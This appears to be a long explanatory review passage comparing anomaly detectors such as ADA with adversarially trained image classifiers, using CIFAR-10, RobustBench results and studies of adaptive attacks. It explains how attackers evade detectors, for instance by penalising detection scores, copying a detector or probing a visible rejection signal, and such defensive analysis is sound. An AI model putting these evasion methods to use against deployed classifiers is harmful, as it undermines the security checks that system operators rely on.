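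Classifiers also disagree when nobody is attacking because, as Miller and colleagues point out, either one can get a clean image wrong. In Bunzel's comparison, the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier is 5.9 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary one. The ordinary classifier is therefore right and the robust one wrong on at least 5.9% of clean images, and each of these images causes a false alarm. That comes to about 59,000 false alarms in a million inputs, compared with 9,999 for the detector in the earlier example. This method also has no threshold to adjust, because it only checks whether two labels match.

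ADA has a milder form of the same problem. When the network mistakes a clean cat for a dog, the activations may well fit "cat" better, just as they would after an attack. In one of Miller and colleagues' tests, ADA flagged 8.45% of all clean images but 15.92% of those the network had mislabelled. The network mislabelled about a tenth of clean images, so roughly a fifth of the false alarms usefully stopped a wrong answer. Removing the mislabelled images from a similar test raised the AUC from 0.876 to 0.916, so the network's mistakes explain only part of ADA's errors. ADA still clearly beat the blurring detector against Carlini and Wagner's attack.

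### Attack strength and the chance of detection

The strength of an evasion attack is the size of the change it makes. Biggio and Roli recommend testing a classifier with a security evaluation curve, which plots its accuracy against the largest change that the attacker may make. Accuracy falls along the curve, since a larger change is more likely to push the input over the decision boundary. Miller and colleagues object that the picture leaves out the detector. A larger change is also more likely to set off an alarm, so what matters is the effective attack success rate, which is a product:

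$$\text{effective success} = (\text{share mislabelled}) \times (\text{share of those that the detector misses})$$

If the first factor rises with strength and the second falls, the product can peak somewhere in the middle.

In the experiments on ADA, Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10 tended to fool the classifier more often as the attack grew stronger, but it also tended to become easier to detect. At the weakest setting, it fooled the classifier only 31% of the time, and ADA had trouble recognising the attacked images, with an AUC of 0.71. For an attacker who knew the classifier but not the detector, the effective success rate peaked at about 13%.

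Miller and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the detector, including its threshold. This attacker goes through the image pixel by pixel, changes each colour value by a small step and keeps the change if it lowers a score. The score is the sum of the size of the total change to the image, a penalty while the classifier is still right and a penalty while the detector still flags the image. The effective success rate peaked at about 25%, at an ℓ2 distance of roughly 2.9. At a distance of 2.5, the detector missed more than 40% of the images that fooled the classifier, but fewer than 40% of attempts fooled the classifier. A more thorough search might succeed more often.

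The false alarm rate in this test was 14%, so the system would turn away about one clean input in seven. The examples in the previous section assumed 1%. The height of the peak also depends on the threshold, so a 13% peak means little without its false alarm rate. In the 2017 paper, ADA missed 19% of one set of Carlini and Wagner attacks at a false alarm rate of 12%, but only 4% at a rate of 28%.

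JSMA behaved much like Carlini and Wagner's attack, and the AUC was above 0.98 once it changed at least 5% of a digit's pixels. For the one-step attack on CIFAR-10, neither the success rate nor the AUC showed a clear trend as the step size changed. Miller and colleagues suggest that the step size has little influence on how far past the boundary the image ends up. This is plausible, but the results for only two of the three attacks support the claim.

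### An attacker who can choose the strength

The fall after the peak is easy to misread because Biggio and Roli plot a limit on the size of the change, while Miller and colleagues plot the average size of the changes the attacker actually made. An attacker allowed a change of size 10 can still make one of size 3, so raising the limit never hurts an attacker who chooses well. If we plot the best possible effective success against the limit, the curve therefore rises to the peak and then stays level.

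On this reading, the two pictures are compatible. The detector limits the attacker's success rate, and the drop beyond the peak affects only attackers who overshoot. Attackers who can't see the detector may well overshoot, because they don't know where the peak is. If attempts are independent, a limit of 13% still allows about one success in eight attempts, and a limit of 25% allows one in four. Miller and colleagues stress that making an attacked image took hundreds of times as much computation as checking one. But making one took only 0.72 seconds on their hardware in 2017, so eight attempts would have taken about six seconds. The limit protects a system much better if the operator responds to the alarms raised by the seven failed attempts.

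In *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018) let the attacker choose in this way. They studied poisoning of the training data rather than evasion, and attacked LASSO, a form of linear regression that ignores the less useful features. An existing attack adds a training point and moves it step by step to where it does the most damage. On data about spam emails, credit applications and votes in Congress, this attack put the poisoned points so far from the real ones that simple outlier detectors found them. Three of the four detectors gave the poisoned points the highest outlier scores on every dataset.

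Frederickson and colleagues then subtracted a penalty for being detectable from the attacker's objective:

$$\text{new objective} = \text{damage} - \phi \times \text{detectability}$$

Here φ sets how much the attacker cares about staying hidden. In the version tested, the penalty is infinite if the poisoned point is more than a chosen distance from its nearest real neighbour, and zero otherwise. The new points mostly blended in with the real data, but they did less damage. In a test on artificial data with no detector, adding a single poisoned point to 50 real ones lowered the accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%. When the defender discarded points too far from their neighbours, an attacker who knew this rule could lower the accuracy only to about 94%. The detector therefore prevented about three quarters of the damage, even though it never caught this attacker.

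This is good evidence for a ceiling, at least in a simple linear model with two features, where a point has to be far from the others to do much harm. But in a deep network, a tiny change in the right direction is enough to flip a label. Frederickson and colleagues draw a similar contrast. They argue that a more robust model forces the attacker to make larger changes, which are easier to detect, and conclude that a secure system needs both defences. If they are right, adversarial training could make attacks easier to detect, though their experiments didn't test this on a deep network.

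### Attacks that move the activations too

ADA's formula shows what must be true for stronger attacks to be easier to catch. The table uses the earlier example of the cat that the network labels "dog", with invented probabilities for three attacks.

| Attack | *P* (dog, cat) | *Q* (dog, cat) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely crosses the boundary | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.55, 0.45) | 0.26 |
| Makes the network confident, but the activations still fit "cat" | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.99, 0.01) | 3.19 |
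| Makes the network confident, and the activations now fit "dog" | (0.98, 0.02) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.004 |

Between the top and middle rows, the attack gets stronger and the score rises twelvefold. In the bottom row, the attack has also moved the activations to where dogs normally are, and the picture scores the same as a clean picture of a dog. Miller and colleagues attribute the rising detection rate to large changes turning an input into an outlier for every class. The basic score doesn't measure this, because it uses only the ratio between two densities. If the activations became a thousand times rarer for both dogs and cats, the score wouldn't change.

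Biggio and Roli describe an experiment on the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot, which had to tell 28 household objects apart. The defence rejected any image whose activations were too far from those of the training images. This worked only against small changes to the image. With larger changes, the activations became indistinguishable from those of the class that the attacker wanted, although the image still looked nothing like that class. The system could then accept a laundry detergent as a cup.

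Biggio and Roli conclude that a sensible attacker will use whatever change is allowed to make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong answer, rather than the smallest change that flips the label. Miller and colleagues reply that this makes sense only against a weak detector that flags nothing but low-confidence predictions. Their reply doesn't cover the robot, whose defence measured distances between activations and did not use confidence. ADA might have done better there because it can compare several layers, and an attack that disguises one layer may leave traces in another. In Miller and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, each of the three layers produced the highest score in at least 23% of detections.

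An attacker can also target the activations, by searching for a small change that gives one layer the activations it would have for a picture of something else. Miller and colleagues discuss an attack of this kind that didn't work reliably on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10. They think matching a whole layer is a much stricter requirement than changing the label, and so takes a larger change to the image. They also accept that a version designed to cause wrong labels could be a serious challenge for ADA, and that the attacker would only need to know which layers the detector examines.

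## Detectors and robust classifiers measured on evasion attacks

In their review, Miller and colleagues compared ADA with two other detectors and also tested the robust network that Mądry and colleagues had trained. This benchmark is a useful starting point, but it is several years old, and Miller's group developed ADA and chose the attacks, the competing detectors and the settings.

### Three detectors on two sets of images

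The tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The classifiers were ordinary networks that correctly labelled 89.47% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 81.73% of clean CIFAR-100 images. The CIFAR-100 accuracy is surprisingly high for a ResNet-18. Bunzel lists 72.92% for a closely related network.

Miller and colleagues attacked the classifiers with Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack (FGSM) and with Carlini and Wagner's attack. For each test image, they picked a wrong category at random and tried to make the classifier choose it. On CIFAR-10, 9,243 FGSM attacks and 9,920 Carlini-Wagner attacks succeeded. They report attacking only images the classifier had labelled correctly, but its 89.47% accuracy on 10,000 images leaves only 8,947 of those, fewer than either count. The discrepancy probably matters little here, because they tested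 all three detectors on the same attacked images.

Miller and colleagues compared ADA with the blurring detector and with OpenMax, which other researchers had designed to spot images from unfamiliar categories. OpenMax has two settings that must be tuned on labelled attacks, so they gave it 137 examples of the one-step attack and 152 of the Carlini-Wagner attack. For CIFAR-100 they gave it 150. They gave ADA no labelled attacks.

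Against the one-step attack on CIFAR-10, the blurring detector came fairly close to ADA, and OpenMax came last despite its examples. Blurring also lowered the system's accuracy on the clean images it let through. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, ADA did far better than both. It also beat them on CIFAR-100, with an AUC above 0.9, somewhat lower than on CIFAR-10.

ADA outperformed OpenMax, but this shows little because OpenMax was designed for a different problem. The comparison with blurring is more informative, and ADA's advantage there depended heavily on the attack. ADA's CIFAR-10 results were also better than the best of those that Carlini and Wagner had published for a range of other detectors, according to a comparison by Miller and colleagues, who accept that an AUC of 0.9 is far from perfect.

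Running the detector takes very little computing time. ADA took 0.00114 seconds per image and blurring took 0.00063, compared with 0.72 seconds to generate one Carlini-Wagner attack. ADA could check a million images in 19 minutes, so false alarms would become a problem for a defender long before computing time did.

ADA also did well at an earlier stage of an attack, when the attacker doesn't know the classifier and sends it queries to train a substitute. In the CIFAR-10 test, the attacker started with 280 images and sent rounds of queries that grew from 280 to 4,480. ADA divided each batch of queries into groups of five and raised an alarm if the highest score in any group passed the threshold. In the later rounds, its AUC rose above 0.97 as the batches grew, while the attacker's substitute was still not very accurate. A robust classifier used alone can't detect this stage of an attack,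 because it answers every query. ADA needs a large batch from the same attacker, so it would probably work less well if the attacker spread the queries over many accounts.

### The test of a robust network

Miller and colleagues then attacked Mądry and colleagues' network with projected gradient descent (PGD), the same kind of multi-step search that adversarial training uses. The network was much more robust than an ordinary one, but about 10 percentage points less accurate on clean images. It also labelled fewer than half of the attacked images correctly once the change exceeded an ℓ2 size of 4. At that size, ADA detected most Carlini-Wagner attacks, so Miller and colleagues concluded that a detector was still badly needed.

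The two results can't be compared directly because the attackers had different knowledge of the defences. The PGD attacker knew the whole defence, which was the robust network and all its weights, while the attacker in the ADA benchmark knew the classifier but not the detector. The highest effective success rate against ADA was about 13% for this attacker and about 25% for one who also knew ADA (see the previous section).

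Attackers also had a harder goal against ADA, where they had to produce one particular wrong label, while any wrong label counted against the robust network. In another of Miller and colleagues' tests, on CIFAR-100, Carlini-Wagner attacks made on a substitute classifier caused the real one to give the intended label 56% of the time, but some wrong label more than 80% of the time. The robust network's score also includes images that it would have mislabelled even without an attack, while the ADA benchmark leaves such images out.

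A change of size 4 may not even mean the same thing in the plot for the robust network as in the plot for ADA. The review treats an ℓ2 size of 4 as equivalent to an ℓ∞ size of 8. If that means 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, the ℓ2 size can't exceed about 1.7 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the plot for the robust network seems to use some other scale.

Tramèr's robust accuracy with detection allows a rough comparison of the two defences. Suppose ADA protects a classifier that correctly classifies 89.47% of clean images, and ADA's threshold flags 14% of clean images, as in the test with an attacker who knew about ADA. If false alarms are equally likely for correctly and incorrectly classified images, the system accepts and correctly labels about 77% of clean images. If an attacker succeeds a quarter of the time, robust accuracy with detection is about 58%, compared with 44.04% for Mądry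 and colleagues' network on the RobustBench leaderboard.

The detector scored higher, but both figures are upper bounds, and its 58% is probably much further above the true value. The 58% comes from one fairly crude search that changed colour values one at a time, whereas the 44.04% comes from AutoAttack's four attacks. ADA also rejected one clean image in seven to reach 58%.

### Robust accuracy since 2017

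Robust classifiers have improved a lot since that test. The RobustBench team started their leaderboard in 2020, when more than 2,000 papers on the subject had appeared and it was still unclear which defences worked. On the April 2026 CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the best model correctly labels 93.68% of clean images and 73.71% of images attacked within a radius of 8/255. That model dates from 2024, and none of the top ten is newer. Bunzel found nothing newer on any of the four leaderboards he examined in 2026.

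That version of the leaderboard doesn't include a 2025 result from Wu, Song and colleagues. Their paper, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reports 95.76% accuracy on clean images and 74.97% under AutoAttack, which they ran themselves. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. Most of the leading CIFAR-10 models are WideResNets, an older design that scans the image with small filters. Wu and colleagues report an improvement of 3.9 points over an earlier leader at 71.07%, but their lead over the current one is 1.3 points.

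| Test set and ℓ∞ radius | Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary network on RobustBench | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues' network (2017) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best on RobustBench (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Transformer by Wu and colleagues (2025) | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Best on RobustBench (2023) | 75.22% | 42.66% |
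| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Transformer by Wu and colleagues (2025) | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best in comparison by Bunzel (2024) | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Much of the improvement on CIFAR-10 seems to come from extra training images. The current leader was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, or 6,000 for every real one. Wu and colleagues measured the effect by training a smaller transformer on different mixtures of real and synthetic images. With real images alone, it labelled 77.16% of clean images correctly and 56.85% under a PGD attack. When nine in ten training images were synthetic, the figures were 94.40% and 73.77%. More data raised both accuracies, at least for this type of network, which overfits badly on small sets of images.

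Some of these numbers may still fall, because RobustBench records a lower figure when someone finds a stronger attack than AutoAttack. This has happened to MeanSparse, which removes small variations in the activations of an adversarially trained network. One MeanSparse model scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, the highest score on the list, but an attack that accounted for MeanSparse's extra step reduced this to 73.10%. On a second network, MeanSparse seemed to raise robust accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the stronger attack reduced it to 68.94%. The ImageNet leader in the table also uses MeanSparse, and its 62.12% could be too high because Bunzel ranks models by AutoAttack alone.

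Robust classifiers, like detectors, can fail completely under a proper test. Some published defences near the bottom of the CIFAR-10 list have robust accuracies of 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00%.

The loss of clean accuracy depends heavily on which ordinary model is the baseline. Bunzel found that the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models were on average 12.0 points below the best ordinary classifier, but only 7.6 points below an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. On ImageNet the gaps were 17.9 and 8.5 points. The most robust models do better than these averages. Wu and colleagues' transformer is 3.7 points below the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and is more accurate than the ordinary network on RobustBench, though an ordinary transformer trained with the same synthetic images might do better still. The ten most robust ImageNet models average 77.94% clean accuracy, which is 13.1 points below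 the best ordinary model and 4.6 below the median one.

The 10-point loss that Miller and colleagues measured is out of date for CIFAR-10, but the best robust models still lose more than 10 points on ImageNet. Under attack, the best CIFAR-10 models misclassify about one image in four, and the best CIFAR-100 models misclassify more than half.

### Costs with measured error rates

The earlier example assumed a detector with a detection rate of 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 0.01, and a robust classifier with a robust accuracy of 0.7 and a 3-point loss of accuracy on clean images. Measured figures for the detector are much worse than assumed. Against an attacker who knew about it, ADA let about 25% of attacks succeed while flagging 14% of clean images. The best CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench labels 73.71% of attacked images correctly and is 5.8 points less accurate on clean images than the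 best ordinary classifier. For Mądry and colleagues' network, the figures are 44.04% and about 12.4 points.

The next table applies the same formula to these rates, with the same invented penalties of 1 for an ordinary error, 5 for a rejection and 1,000 for a miss. The totals are in thousands of units per million inputs.

| Attacked inputs per million | No defence | ADA | Mądry and colleagues' network | Best on RobustBench |
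|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.0 | 725.3 | 179.5 | 84.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000.0 | 953.1 | 683.1 | 321.0 |
| 10,000 | 10,000.0 | 3,230.5 | 5,718.4 | 2,686.6 |

ADA's false alarms alone add about 700,000 units of loss, which is why it does so badly when attacks are rare. At 1,000 attacks per million, it is barely better than no defence. It beats Mądry and colleagues' network at 10,000 attacks per million, but it never beats the newer robust classifier.

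The result depends heavily on the penalty for a rejection. If the penalty is 1 unit instead of 5, ADA's total at 1,000 attacks falls to about 391,000, well below the 2017 network's total and not far above the 2024 network's. A higher threshold would also reduce false alarms but let more attacks through. The table leaves out any benefit from what an operator can do after an alarm. However, the attacks on ADA and on the robust networks differed in size and method, and ADA was attacked less thoroughly than RobustBench's models in the tests used here.

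### One measure for both defences

RobustBench doesn't record rejections, so it can't be used to rank detectors. Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019) provide a better comparison in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*. They built a system that can reject inputs, attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked, and measured its errors in a way that also applies to classifiers that never reject.

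They trained a separate detector for each category. The cat detector, for example, learns to accept clean images of cats and to refuse everything else. The training loop alters the images of other things so that they look as much like cats to the detector as the radius allows:

$$\min_{\theta_k}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \notin k}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(h_k(x+\delta),0\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\in k}\Big[L\big(h_k(x),1\big)\Big]$$

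Here $h_k$ is the detector for category *k*, with weights $\theta_k$, and its target is 1 for "accept" and 0 for "refuse". This is the nested search from adversarial training, except that the attacker alters only the images from outside the category. Because these detectors learn from attacks, they aren't anomaly detectors in the sense used here.

Yin and colleagues used the detectors in two ways. In the integrated version, an ordinary classifier picks a category, and the detector for that category accepts or rejects the image. The version they call generative has no separate classifier. It picks the category whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is too low.

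Each system received two scores: the share of clean images that it labelled correctly and didn't reject, and the share of attacked images that it mislabelled and didn't reject. A robust classifier without a reject option has to label every image, so every wrong label counts against it. The attack on the integrated version first changed the classifier's label and then tried to fool the detectors.

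On handwritten digits, the reject option helped most against changes larger than those used in training. Mądry and colleagues' network and the new system were both trained at a radius of 0.3. Mądry and colleagues' network mislabelled 8% of attacked digits at that radius and 94.1% at 0.4, where the generative version of the new system still resisted attack. The integrated version caught every attack aimed only at the classifier, but it was weaker than the generative version against an attacker who knew about the detectors.

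On the harder CIFAR-10 images, rejection didn't clearly improve on a robust classifier of the same period. Mądry and colleagues' network labelled 87.35% of clean images correctly and mislabelled 53.11% of attacked images at 8/255. The generative system made about the same share of mistakes. The integrated version could match an ordinary classifier's clean accuracy, but only by letting through many more attacks.

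The generative system also has the advantage of being less likely to accept meaningless inputs, which an anomaly detector is partly meant to reject. When Yin and colleagues started from random noise and searched for images that Mądry and colleagues' network would confidently label, the results were hardly recognisable to a person. Images that the generative system scored highly looked like the relevant category.

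The attacks in this comparison are old. Mądry and colleagues' network had an error rate of 53.11% under Yin and colleagues' PGD attack, but AutoAttack raises it to nearly 56%, and a newer attack might well increase the generative system's errors too. The generative system also needs a separate detector for each of the ten categories. Yin and colleagues list the computation required as a major drawback, and for ImageNet they trained only one detector, for dogs.

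Stutz, Hein and Schiele's CCAT adds a reject option with less computation. It trains a single network to become less confident as an attack moves an image further from the original, then rejects images with low confidence. In Chen and colleagues' test on digits, CCAT scored 75.5%, while Mądry and colleagues' network labelled only about 6% of attacked digits correctly at the same radius, though that network had been trained for smaller changes. Most of CCAT's lead disappears if honest users need answers, because tiny changes to an image are enough to make CCAT reject it.

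Newer anomaly detectors have mixed results as well. *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025), a master's thesis at Leiden University, adapts a method that factories use to find defective products. Several student networks learn to copy the activations of a pretrained teacher network on clean images. The students are not trained on attacked images, so they should copy the teacher badly on them. The size of the disagreement is the anomaly score.

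Rojas compared this detector with three others on four sets of images. When the attacker didn't know about the detectors, his did best on two of the sets, and on the other two it was about as good as the others against large changes to the images. He then used a version of PGD designed to fool the classifier and lower the anomaly score at the same time. His detector was the only one that still worked on two sets, and all four failed on the other two.

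### Adding a detector to a robust classifier

Rojas expects his detector to work best on large changes and suggests robust training for small ones. Frederickson and colleagues also recommended using both. Combining the two defences ought to work better than using either alone, but Miller and colleagues didn't test a combination in their benchmark. They tested ADA only on ordinary networks, and they tested Mądry and colleagues' network without a detector.

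We can work out how good the detector would have to be. Let *a* be the robust classifier's clean accuracy, *r* its robust accuracy, *f* the detector's false alarm rate and *d* the share of otherwise successful attacks that it catches. If false alarms fall evenly, the robust accuracy with detection is

$$(1-f)\,\big[\,r + d\,(a-r)\,\big]$$

This is higher than *r* when

$$d \;>\; \frac{f\,r}{(1-f)(a-r)}$$

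For the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, *a* is 93.68% and *r* is 73.71%. The detector can therefore help only with the 20% of images that the classifier gets right when clean and wrong under attack. With a false alarm rate of 1%, it needs to catch 4% of the attacks on those images to improve the score. A false alarm rate of 5% raises that requirement to 19%, and a rate of 14% raises it to 60%.

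ADA stopped about three quarters of attacks at a false alarm rate of 14%. If it did equally well on top of this classifier, robust accuracy with detection would rise from 73.7% to about 76.3%, but the share of clean images labelled correctly would fall from 93.7% to about 80.6%. In most uses, that loss outweighs the gain. A detector that caught far fewer attacks but raised very few false alarms would work better with this classifier. If it flagged 1% of clean images and caught 30% of the attacks that fool the classifier, robust accuracy with detection would be about 78.9%, and 92.7% of clean images would still be labelled correctly.

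The condition is harder to meet than it looks from these small percentages, because *d* has to hold against an attacker who knows both parts. But that attacker has to fool both parts with the same change and stay within the radius.

Another way to combine the defences is to blend an ordinary classifier with a robust one and always give a label. The CIFAR-10 list on RobustBench has two such systems. MixedNUTS correctly labels 95.19% of clean images and 69.71% of attacked ones. The other system, which uses a third network to set the balance between the two classifiers, scores 95.23% and 68.06%. The closest single robust network on the list, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images, scores 93.25% and 70.69%. Compared with that network, MixedNUTS gains about 2 points on clean images and loses about 1 under attack, which is worthwhile for a system that receives mostly clean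 inputs and can't reject any of them.

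## What the attacker knows about the detector

ADA let through about 13% of attacks when the attacker knew only the classifier, and about 25% when the attacker also knew ADA. Miller and colleagues argue that the attacker who doesn't know the detector is the realistic one. They accept that an attacker may know the classifier, because the best type of classifier for a task is often common knowledge and an attacker can train a substitute on their own data or on the classifier's outputs. They think a detector is harder to copy, because there are many designs and no standard one, and because an attacker can't query a detector that reports its alarms only to the operator.

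If they are right, full knowledge of the detector, including its threshold, has to come from an insider. Miller and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect an anomaly detector to stop an insider, because organisations have other defences for that, such as limiting what each employee knows and watching for suspicious behaviour. They also suggest that the system could pick one of several defences at random for each input, so that even an insider couldn't tell which one an attack would face.

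They add that an attacker who knows everything about a robust classifier and can change the input without limit will also nearly always succeed, unless a person happens to look at the input. This is true, but it doesn't make the two defences equal. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench labels 73.71% of images correctly under attacks that use full knowledge of the model but change each pixel value by at most 8/255, so its accuracy under these attacks doesn't depend on keeping anything secret.

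### Kerckhoffs's principle

The opposing view comes from cryptography. In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can change a key much faster than it can replace a whole cipher system. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, hold detectors to an even stricter standard. They say a designer must show that an attacker who knows about the detector can't evade it, and in their hardest test the attacker knows both the detector's design and its trained parameters.

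Miller and colleagues object that this standard ignores false alarms and may be impossible to meet. The objection about false alarms is unfair, because Carlini and Wagner also ask designers to report the detection rate at a false alarm rate of 1%. The standard may well be impossible to meet, but a defender still needs to know how far a detector falls short of it. Biggio and Roli use the fully informed attacker to estimate this worst case.

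### Ten detectors re-examined

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors for adversarial examples, taken from the first seven papers to propose them. They used handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, with their own attack, which looks for the smallest change that works. The table shows some of the results. Its last column gives how much larger the changes had to be than against an unprotected classifier.

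| Detector | Older, simpler attacks | Carlini and Wagner's attack, attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker who knows the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "attacked" category in the classifier (digits) | Nearly 100% caught | 98.5% caught | Every attack succeeds, with changes 10% larger |
| Network that reads the classifier's inner layers (CIFAR-10) | 99% caught | 81% caught, with 28% false alarms | Changes 34% larger, still invisible |
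| Disagreement when parts of the network switch off at random (digits) | 96% caught, with under 1% false alarms | 75% caught | Changes 80% larger, close to visible |
| The same detector (CIFAR-10) | – | 95% caught | Changes five times as large, still invisible |

Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, even when the attacker didn't know about them. Against an attacker who did know, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images. The detector that ADA builds on was one of these two. On digits, it forced the attacker to make changes 86% larger, enough that people could begin to notice them, but it didn't work on CIFAR-10.

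One detector seemed to have found a general statistical difference between clean and attacked images. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border pixels of the digit images, which are almost always black in clean images but slightly brighter after an attack. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border.

Seven of the ten detectors had no released code, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt them. They found the inner-layer detector very hard to train, and a poor copy could make a detector look worse than it is. But poor copying doesn't explain the main result, because the rebuilt detectors in the first two rows caught almost all of the simpler attacks and still failed against an attacker who knew about them.

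### Thirteen defences re-examined

Almost no designers had tested their defences against adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did so by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined whether this testing had solved the problem. It covered thirteen defences from leading conferences, including both robust classifiers and detectors. Each defence's designers claimed that it withstood an attacker with full knowledge of it.

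Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences to well below the original claims. Most were no more robust than a baseline model without the defence. Twelve of the teams that designed the defences agreed that the attacks worked, and the other didn't reply. One of the thirteen was Yin and colleagues' system of separate detectors for each category, so its results on digits in the previous section are too optimistic.

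These results are a reason to doubt new defences of both kinds, since a designer's own adaptive attack is often too weak. They also suggest caution about combining defences. Tramèr and colleagues found that many combinations of adversarial training with another defence were less robust than adversarial training alone, although many papers claim that their method and adversarial training work better together than either does alone.

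More recent work doesn't show a clear improvement. In Rojas's 2025 tests, informed attacks defeated all four detectors on half of the image sets. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews a decade of broken defences and concludes that no current one is satisfactory, though it reports no new tests of detectors. It also criticises adversarial training, which has survived adaptive attacks but scales poorly to large models and doesn't protect against kinds of attack it wasn't trained on. Tramèr, who examined claims for fourteen detectors in a 2022 paper, points out that detectors still lack the agreed tests and long-standing baselines that robust classifiers have.

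### Attacks on an unseen detector

An attacker may know a detector's design without having the trained detector itself. Kerckhoffs's principle assumes a similar situation, in which the attacker knows everything about a system except the key. Here the trained detector is the key. Miller and colleagues say nobody has shown that a substitute detector closely matches the real one. But Carlini and Wagner had already shown, in the 2017 paper that Miller and colleagues criticise, that attacks developed on a substitute can work on the real detector.

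One study split the training data in half and trained a detector of the same design on each half. The attacker could see one detector and had to evade the other. On images of digits, attacks that fooled the attacker's copy of the inner-layer detector also fooled the defender's 84% of the time. This rose to 98% when the changes to the images were 28% larger. For the detector that ADA builds on, the attacker needed only 5% of the training data to make a good enough copy, and the changes didn't have to be any larger.

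If a detector's design leaks, an attacker may therefore still be able to evade it after it is retrained on different data. ADA also models how common different activations are, so it could have the same weakness, although evidence from digits may not carry over to harder images.

Carlini and Wagner's test doesn't cover an attacker who also doesn't know the design. Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) come closer to this case in *Beware the Black-Box*. They tested nine defences, two of which included a detector, against attackers who couldn't see the trained model. In the stronger version of the attack, which needed a lot of data, the attacker had some or all of the training images, asked the defended system to label them and trained a substitute model on those labels. Seven of the nine defences improved security by less than 25% compared with no defence.

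Mahmood and colleagues also explain why a "white box" test, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the defence, can miss the worst case. Some defences hide the gradients, which show how each pixel affects the loss. An attack that relies on gradients then fails, but one that only queries the system may succeed.

### Choosing a defence at random

Suppose a system picks one of three detectors at random for each input. An attack that evades only one of them gets through a third of the time, but an attack that evades all three gets through whichever one is picked. Random choice therefore works only if an attack on one detector usually fails against the others.

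Randomness can make attacks more difficult, but the results here don't support relying on it to stop an insider. The detector in the table that switches off parts of the network at random was the best of the ten Carlini and Wagner tested, and they considered randomness the most promising direction for future work. Even so, 98% of informed attacks on it succeeded. Miller and colleagues' own review describes a simpler classifier that adds random noise to its weights, which on some data only reduced the success rate of evasion attacks from 80% to 65%.

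### When a rejection reveals the detector

In a footnote, Miller and colleagues concede that a system shouldn't answer "don't know" to an attacked input if the attacker might see the answer, because the attacker could then query the detector. This is a serious problem for their case, since several benefits they claim for detection depend on a response the attacker can see. If the system asks for more proof of identity or blocks an account, the attacker learns that the detector flagged the input.

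Keeping the alarm silent is also difficult, because the system still has to give some answer. If it returns the classifier's label, the attacker gets the wrong label they wanted. If it returns a different label, an attacker with a good copy of the classifier will notice that it isn't the expected one. A silent alarm is therefore useful mainly where the operator has time to act before the wrong label does any harm. For example, an online shop can accept a suspicious order and check it before posting the parcel, but a door lock has to refuse entry straight away.

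Digital watermarking, which hides a pattern in an image or recording to identify illegal copies, has the same problem. *Fraternal Twins* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2017) describes how an attacker can use any program that reports whether a file contains a watermark, altering a copy until the program no longer finds one. The attacker needs only a yes or no, and a detector that visibly rejects inputs gives the same kind of answer. If 256 possible steps separate an accepted image from a rejected one, the attacker can find where the answer changes in eight queries by halving the range each time.

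### Detecting the queries

A defender can also look for signs that someone is probing the system. In Miller and colleagues' tests, ADA detected queries meant to train a substitute, with an AUC above 0.97 in the later rounds on CIFAR-10 (see the previous section) and 0.97 or higher on digits. Attackers who send random pixels should be even easier to catch, because those images don't resemble any category. However, the tests used a published attack that made no attempt to avoid a detector. An attacker who already has enough data to train a good substitute may not need to send queries.

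*AdvQDet* (2024) claims that ordinary detectors of adversarial examples can't catch an attacker's intermediate queries. ADA's results contradict this for queries used to train a substitute. But some attackers don't use a substitute and instead send many slightly different versions of one image to find the decision boundary. Each version may look normal on its own, so the pattern is visible only across the series.

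*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) presents a detector that keeps a history of queries and raises an alarm if a new image is too close to the most similar earlier ones. The paper also introduces query blinding, a class of attacks that aim to get around such detectors.

Later papers found further weaknesses. According to *Blacklight* (2020), the 2019 detector clears its history after each alarm and catches only a small share of an attack's queries, so a persistent attacker with several accounts can continue the attack. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports that informed attackers can adjust the size and direction of their steps so that no two queries are similar enough to trigger an alarm. Both papers propose rival detectors, so their authors have a reason to stress the faults of older ones.

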